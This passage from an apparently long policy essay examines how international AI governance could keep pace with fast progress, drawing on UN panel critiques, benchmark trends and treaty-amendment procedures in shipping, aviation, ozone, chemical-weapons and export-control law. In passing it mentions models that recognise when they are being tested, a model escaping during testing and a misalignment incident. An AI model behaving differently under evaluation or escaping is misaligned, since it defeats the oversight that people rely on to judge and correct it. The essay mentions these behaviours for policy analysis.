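Oweke also criticises the founding resolution as vague, because it did not specify how the panel's working rules would be decided. At the IPCC, all member states decide such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it has assessed.

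The ozone panel's example suggests that the AI panel should publish its members' interests and keep them from working on passages about their own employers, rather than exclude everyone with ties to industry. Excluding them would make the panel look more independent, but it would also remove some of the people who best understand current systems.

Other critics object to what the panel wrote. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel tries to define AI neutrally and so avoids mentioning the people who develop and train the systems. The panel's first brief, dated 21 September, examined the Hugging Face attack. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treats the incident mainly as a failure to align the models, when it was also a failure of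 corporate oversight.

The objection matters because one explanation supports more technical research and the other supports holding a company liable. It also shows that the text can be political even without government involvement. However, the panel published its brief about two months after OpenAI confirmed the attack. If governments had needed to approve the brief, the American delegation would have had an obvious reason to dispute its description of an American company, and the dispute could have taken many months.

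### What a year's delay can hide

AI scores on one mathematics test show how much a slow assessment can miss. Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, when the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Epoch AI had revised the test in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the revision is very unlikely to explain most of the 93-point rise.

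The rise averaged about 6.6 points a month over the fourteen months. At that rate, six-month-old evidence would have understated the best score by about 40 points, and year-old evidence by almost 80. But progress comes in jumps when companies release new models, so an assessment can become badly outdated in a day.

The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI charts FrontierMath results for the easier Tiers 1 to 3, where the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The chart ends in spring 2026. According to the report's web page, the next annual report is due in May 2027, so the chart will be about a year old by then unless the panel updates it in a brief.

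A mathematics score measures danger only indirectly, but in their October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues called mathematical reasoning particularly important to monitor because it improves performance in other areas, including AI research. A regulator still relying on the 5% figure in September 2026 could have concluded that AI was years away from research-level mathematics and seen no urgency in preparing for automated AI research.

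### When government approval is worth the wait

Pouget and colleagues recommended two reports and wanted the UN to produce the slower one. They warned that this report could lose political acceptance if it were left to scientists. The General Assembly nevertheless chose scientists to write the UN's report. As a result, the world has two expert reports on AI that are produced fairly quickly, and neither contains findings that governments have approved.

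That may not matter to a government that already wants to act. It matters more when a rule would burden a government, because its negotiators can reject evidence they never accepted. As the 2018 climate dispute showed, approval makes it harder for them to reject the evidence but does not prevent it.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise before the panel existed. Working groups of experts would publish every six months, and a committee with no ties to industry or government would combine their findings into a yearly report. A council of 40 states would review the yearly report, but the experts' wording would stand unless two-thirds of the council (27 states) voted to change it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent.

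Under this rule, a government that disliked a sentence could object in print without delaying the report. The United States or China could use a footnote to dismiss an inconvenient finding, but other governments would know which sentence it disputed. The council would also have to approve the whole report by a two-thirds vote, so 14 states together could still block it. The experts should therefore be free to publish their own version on the due date, whatever the council decides.

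An AI body could also set a different schedule for each kind of finding. Its staff could publish test scores and compute estimates within days of a major model release, without needing government approval. Independent experts could interpret the results every six months and issue an extra brief after a serious incident. Governments could approve a short summary every two years, limited to findings that change slowly. For example, a statement approved in early 2026 that some models can recognise when they are being tested would still be correct in December, whereas one about the best Tier 4 score would probably have been out of date within days.

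Someone also has to need the report on the day it is due. The influenza experts rarely miss their February date because vaccine factories are waiting for their recommendation. Members could create a similar need for the AI assessment by agreeing to review their thresholds one month after each six-monthly deadline, using whatever evidence the experts had published by then.

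## Changing the rules without renegotiating the treaty

Reviewing the thresholds every six months helps only if the members can also change them quickly. Ordinary treaty amendments are far too slow because they need ratification, which can take years even when hardly anyone objects. In November 1991, the members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, voted to write one of its committees into its founding convention. The change took effect in December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*. i-law lists further changes to the convention, from December 2021, as still not in force.

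The usual solution is to divide the treaty into a main text and annexes. The main text contains duties that governments want to keep unchanged for decades, such as admitting inspectors. The annexes contain details that will go out of date, such as lists of chemicals and numerical limits. Members can change an annex by a quicker procedure that they accept when they join, so each government consents to rules that nobody has written yet. Treaties differ in how far they let a government withdraw that consent.

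### Shipping: silence counts as consent

The 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, had no quick way to make amendments. Its members adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973. Each needed formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and IMO's *Conventions* reports that none of them got it. The number of acceptances required also rose as more states joined. If a treaty enters into force with 25 ratifications and grows to 150 parties, an amendment needs 100 acceptances.

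In 1974 governments replaced the treaty with a new one that included all six amendments and a procedure called tacit acceptance. A technical change now takes effect on a set date unless enough members object. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces the steps:

1. A government proposes a change, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before the debate.
2. The IMO's safety committee, in which every party can take part, adopts it by two-thirds of those present and voting. At least a third of all parties must be present.
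3. The parties then have two years to object. Two-thirds of those voting can shorten this to as little as one year.
4. The change fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
5. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected.

A government that objects can ignore the change, but other countries may then refuse to recognise its ships' certificates on that subject. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, while other countries must keep recognising its certificates.

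A government that did nothing used to help block a change, but under the new rule it accepts the change. The IMO says amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. Counting the six months of circulation, the quickest route from proposal to binding rule takes about two years. Ansari reports that the training compute of frontier AI systems has doubled roughly every six months. At that rate, it would increase about 16-fold in two years.

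### Aviation: departing from a rule in the open

ICAO, the international aviation organisation, keeps its technical standards in 19 annexes to its 1944 treaty. Two-thirds of its 36-state Council must vote for a change. The change then becomes effective unless a majority of all member states disapprove, and ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that a majority had never done so in more than 70 years. The Council normally votes in March, and airlines and regulators apply the new standard from November.

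A state that cannot or will not comply with a standard files a "difference" with ICAO, explaining how its practice departs from the standard, and ICAO informs every other state. Aircraft or pilots that fall short of the standard may then need permission from each country they enter. Governments outside the Council can accept rules written by its 36 members because they are able to opt out. Other states can tolerate these opt-outs since they may refuse entry to unsafe aircraft.

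The main text of the aviation treaty changes much more slowly. In October 1990 the members adopted ICAO's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to Article 50(a)* (1990) to add three seats to the Council. The amendment was still not in force in January 2000, according to ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000).

Even the annexes take longer to change than the eight months between March and November suggest. ICAO says a new standard typically takes about two years to go from first proposal to adoption, which brings the total to about 32 months. At the same rate, training compute would grow about 40-fold in that time. Much of the time goes on technical drafting, which a better voting rule would not shorten.

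### The ozone treaty: one vote binds everyone

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets its parties "adjust" the controls on chemicals that the treaty already covers. They must receive a proposal six months ahead and try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. At first, the countries in that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured rich countries. Since the London Amendment of 1990, the two-thirds must instead include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting.

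An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. Under the provision quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, it normally takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies the parties. The adjustments they agreed on in Vienna on 7 December 1995 took effect for all of them on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The adjustments of November 1992, which the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* also describes as binding on all parties, moved the rich countries' deadline for ending CFC production from 2000 to 1996.

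Governments accepted this loss of control partly because it is narrowly limited. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* records that the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment at a single meeting in September 1997. In 2016, they adopted an amendment adding HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases. It took effect in 2019, but China accepted it only in 2021 and the United States only in 2022.

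| Rules | Who adopts a change | Who can stop it afterwards | Who can stay out | Time from adoption to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS annexes | Two-thirds of parties voting | More than a third of parties, or owners of half the tonnage | Any party that objects in time | 18 to 24 months |
| Aviation annexes | Two-thirds of the Council | A majority of all member states | Any state that files a difference | About 8 months |
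| Montreal adjustments | All parties by consensus, or two-thirds with a double majority | Nobody | Nobody | 6 months after notice |
| Chemical weapons lists | The Executive Council recommends, and silence for 90 days means approval | Any party can send it to the full conference | Nobody | About 6 months after notice |

### How long the Novichok amendment took

The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for changing its rules looks fast as written, but its members have used it to add chemicals only once, after an attack with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed.

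- **4 March 2018:** Attackers poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blames Russia, which denies responsibility.
- **16 October 2018:** The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of these chemicals to Schedule 1, the strictest list. Russia later proposes a list of its own.
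- **14 January 2019:** The OPCW's Executive Council recommends the Western proposal by consensus. In February it declines to recommend Russia's.
- **April 2019:** Russia objects to the Western proposal, which sends the decision to the annual conference of all parties.
- **27 November 2019:** Russia has dropped a disputed part of its list, and the conference adopts both proposals.
- **7 June 2020:** The changes take effect.

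The whole process took about 27 months. If training compute doubles every six months, it grows about 23-fold in that time, so an AI threshold that was right on the day of an accident would be badly outdated by the time members changed it.

The convention's waiting periods explain less than half of the delay. More than seven months passed before anyone made a proposal, and another ten passed between the Council's recommendation and the conference. If Russia had not objected, the Western proposal could have taken effect around October 2019, after about 19 months, but training compute would still have grown about ninefold in that time.

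The delay did less harm than it might have, because the convention's main text bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The Salisbury attack was already illegal. Listing the chemicals added duties to declare them and admit inspectors. An AI treaty could likewise ban the release of any model that gives amateurs serious help in making a biological weapon, and use thresholds only to decide whom to inspect. An outdated threshold would then weaken inspections without making a dangerous model legal.

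### Wassenaar and the cost of another veto

Full participation and up-to-date rules conflict most when updates require consensus, because each new member can block an update on its own.

Consensus can work well among countries with a common purpose. During the Cold War, seventeen Western-aligned countries ran COCOM, a committee that restricted sales of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc. COCOM also required unanimity, but all its members wanted to keep that technology from the same adversary. Its members closed it in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it two years later, included Russia from the start and now has 42 members.

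The members, including Russia, kept updating their control lists until relations collapsed over Ukraine. Russia then blocked updates by using its veto, which the rules allow, so better inspections or penalties would not have helped. Wasil and colleagues nevertheless discuss the blocking as a case of non-compliance.

The other members acted outside the arrangement. In September 2024 the United States set its own controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, with easier terms for sales to countries that adopted matching controls. Britain, France and Japan adopted similar controls, and the EU added many of the same items to its list in 2025. They could do this quickly because the Wassenaar lists are not legally binding and each member writes its own export law. However, exporters now have to check several lists, and members that have not copied the new controls can still sell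 the items.

The same workaround would suit rules on AI chips, since a few friendly countries control the supply. It would not work for a limit on training if the companies that most needed limiting were based in the country blocking the update.

### When members fight over the procedure

No single country can veto changes to international shipping rules, yet members of the International Maritime Organization recently failed to pass an important one. In April 2025 they approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which combined a fuel standard with charges on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. They planned to adopt it that October as a change to an annex of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, and bring it into force by tacit acceptance 16 months later.

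At the October meeting, some governments proposed explicit acceptance instead, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, a shipowners' association. BIMCO explains that because the draft's fixed dates began as soon as the 16 months ended, waiting for ratifications would have put the timetable in doubt and perhaps ended the framework. The United States had also threatened the framework's supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. The members never voted on which procedure to use. They voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*.

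The next round ended on 4 December 2026, again without a vote on adoption. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that members will negotiate a new text meant to take effect in 2029, two years later than planned. *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (Carbon Brief, 2026) describes the new text as weaker than the measures agreed earlier. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a split could complicate later work on guidelines and verification.

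Tacit acceptance has worked for fifty years on subjects such as lifeboats and fire doors, where most governments have no strong opinion. It speeds up decisions by counting a government's silence as consent, so it helps much less when a powerful government campaigns against the change. A new format for AI incident reports would probably pass as easily as a lifeboat standard, but a lower cap on training compute could stop a company's next model, and that company's government would fight it as hard as the United States fought the shipping charge.

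### What each remedy costs in consent

Negotiators have five main ways to keep one member from freezing the rules, and each takes something different from the members:

| Remedy | How it helps | What members give up |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority | One objector cannot block a change | A government may have to obey a rule it voted against |
| Double majority | Neither of two groups can outvote the other | Each group gives the other a veto |
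| Opt-out | Opponents have less reason to block | The rule no longer covers everyone |
| Expiry date | Members can accept an uncertain rule for a while | Nobody can count on the rule lasting |
| Delegation to technical staff | Changes can take days or weeks | Governments lose their say over individual changes |

A double majority would work differently in AI than it did for the ozone layer. Suppose a change needed the support of two-thirds of all parties and a majority of the governments with major developers. If the United States and China were the only such governments, both would have to agree, so each would have a veto. If the rule instead required the support of countries with half the world's AI computing power, Gomes's figures imply that the United States would have a veto and China would not, which would give China little reason to sign.

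The founders will probably have to let both powers veto changes to the most important limits. They could rule out vetoes on everything else, including test methods, reporting forms and review dates. They could also make vetoes less useful for delaying changes. For example, a government that objected to a stricter limit could get 90 days to argue its case, but its own developers would have to follow the stricter limit until the final vote.

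Opt-outs suit rules that protect only the states that follow them, and rules where other countries can keep out the harm from a breach, as they can by turning away an aircraft. A state that uses its own format for incident reports causes mild inconvenience, but one that opts out of a limit on dangerous models exposes everyone, because its neighbours cannot stop a copied file at the border.

Advance consent can also conflict with national law. In 2006 a US federal appeals court held that a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties, on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, was not enforceable law in American courts. The court warned that treating it as law would raise serious constitutional problems. The parties' decision was not an adjustment, which the treaty expressly makes binding. Even so, American senators would want to know which future limits they were accepting before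 they let foreign governments vote on what OpenAI or Google may train.

Expiry dates can make it easier for members to delegate rule-making. For example, the body's staff could issue an emergency rule that lapsed after six months unless the members confirmed it. American drug regulators have a similar power. In February 2018 they temporarily banned all fentanyl-related substances as a class, because chemists could avoid a ban on named drugs by changing a molecule slightly. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in July 2025. The temporary order let regulators act years before Congress settled the matter, but the ban risked lapsing at each deadline.

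### Revising a compute threshold

The EU already has a quick procedure for changing the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can change the number through a delegated act, which needs no new legislation. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission's power to make such changes runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews unless Parliament or the Council opposes it.

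In April 2026 Ansari described the threshold as static and noted that the Act has no automatic formula for adjusting it. If the threshold had doubled every six months since August 2024, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by December 2026. A fast procedure for changing a threshold has no effect until someone starts it, so a treaty should set dates on which members must vote to change or confirm its threshold.

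An automatic formula would avoid repeated votes, but it could go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose the threshold doubles every six months while frontier training compute starts to double only every nine. After three years, the threshold would be 64 times as high, but the largest training runs would be only 16 times as large. If the threshold started at half the size of the largest run, it would end up at twice the size of the largest run and cover no developers. The members would need to correct the formula at each review.

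They would also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically, which would let a small regulator concentrate on the largest training runs. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues want to stop dangerous training altogether, so in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) they propose adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing than before.

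Such a threshold might have to fall quickly. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2 matched Qwen3-Max three months later with little more than a quarter of the computing. A threshold meant to catch every model at that level would therefore have had to drop by almost three-quarters in those three months, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a safety margin.

An AI treaty needs at least two compute thresholds, one that rises with the largest training runs and one that falls as training becomes more efficient, with separate rules for changing each.

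### What training compute leaves out

Training compute has also become a less reliable indicator of what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training. One is inference-time computing, which lets a model work longer before it answers. It has produced especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

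As a rough rule, a language model performs two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, it produces. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it reasons for a million tokens first, it uses about 1,000 times as much compute and may solve a problem it would otherwise fail to solve. Its training compute is the same in both cases, so a training-compute threshold applies equally to both uses.

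Distillation causes a different problem, because a model trained on an older model's outputs gains some of that model's ability without repeating the computation used to train it. Regulators could add the older model's training compute to the new model's total, but a company that copied a rival's model through ordinary customer accounts would not know that figure, and the rival would probably not supply it.

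Changing the number in an annex will not fix these problems if the annex measures the wrong thing. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advise policymakers to be ready to revise or replace the metric as well as its value. The treaty's main text should therefore not mention FLOP. It could refer instead to "the measures listed in the annex", so that members could add inference-time computing, or a measure nobody uses yet, without ratifying an amendment.

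Some rules become outdated because the assumptions behind them stop holding. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before AI agents were in common use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act implicitly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that companies in the supply chain have clearly separate roles. Agents that choose their own tools and adapt as they work fit those assumptions poorly, and changing a threshold would not correct this.

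### Whether capability triggers last longer

A capability trigger applies a rule when a model can do something dangerous, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. The danger changes slowly. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pandemic pathogen will be just as dangerous in 2030, even if training it costs a hundredth as much by then.

The tests for that danger go out of date much faster. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of its ten attempts. A trigger based on a single success would have covered it, but one that required success in half of all attempts would not have. The result might also change if testers gave the model more time to reason or better tools. Someone has to specify the required success rate, reasoning time and tools, and revise them as models improve.

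Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger for a pause, because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, doubt compute thresholds as well as tests, arguing that compute and model size are often poor proxies for harm and that test results are often weak evidence of performance on real tasks. They would mainly regulate how people use AI and what effects it has.

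That approach makes sense for hiring software or a medical chatbot, where a regulator can correct a harmful use after finding it. It comes too late for a model that escapes during testing, or for open weights that someone has already downloaded. Those cases need a rule that applies before release, even if it relies on a crude measure.

Parts of such a rule could change at different speeds. The main text would describe the forbidden capabilities, and changing it would require ratification. An annex would set the compute thresholds used to select training runs for early scrutiny, and members would vote on those thresholds every six months. Technical staff would choose the tests and could replace one within days if its questions leaked or every model passed it.

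### Easy changes can also weaken the rules

Critics of flexible rules point out that a majority able to tighten a limit can usually loosen it by the same procedure. In December 2020 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from the most restrictive list in the main drug treaty. If one government in favour had voted against, the proposal would have failed. Experts at the World Health Organization had recommended the change, so the vote brought the rule into line with the evidence. An AI body might face an equally close vote on a proposal its experts opposed.

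Making rules hard to change does not reliably protect them. The EU needed new legislation to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and it passed it in June 2026. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. Gardhouse and colleagues give the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system. Industry and governments that want weaker rules can often secure the votes to change them, while a slow procedure also delays technical corrections that few people oppose.

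The founders could require a larger majority for loosening a limit than for tightening it, such as three-quarters instead of two-thirds. But a government that knows a limit will be hard to loosen may insist on a weaker one at the start. The members would also argue over what counts as loosening. For example, raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would release some developers from their duties, but it might also let the EU's 36 evaluators examine the remaining models properly.

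The case for the larger majority is strongest where a mistake would be permanent. If a limit on releasing open weights is too strict, companies lose sales and researchers lose access, but the members can correct it at the next review. A month under a limit that is too loose may be enough for a dangerous model to spread to thousands of computers, and the members could not recall it by voting to tighten the limit later.
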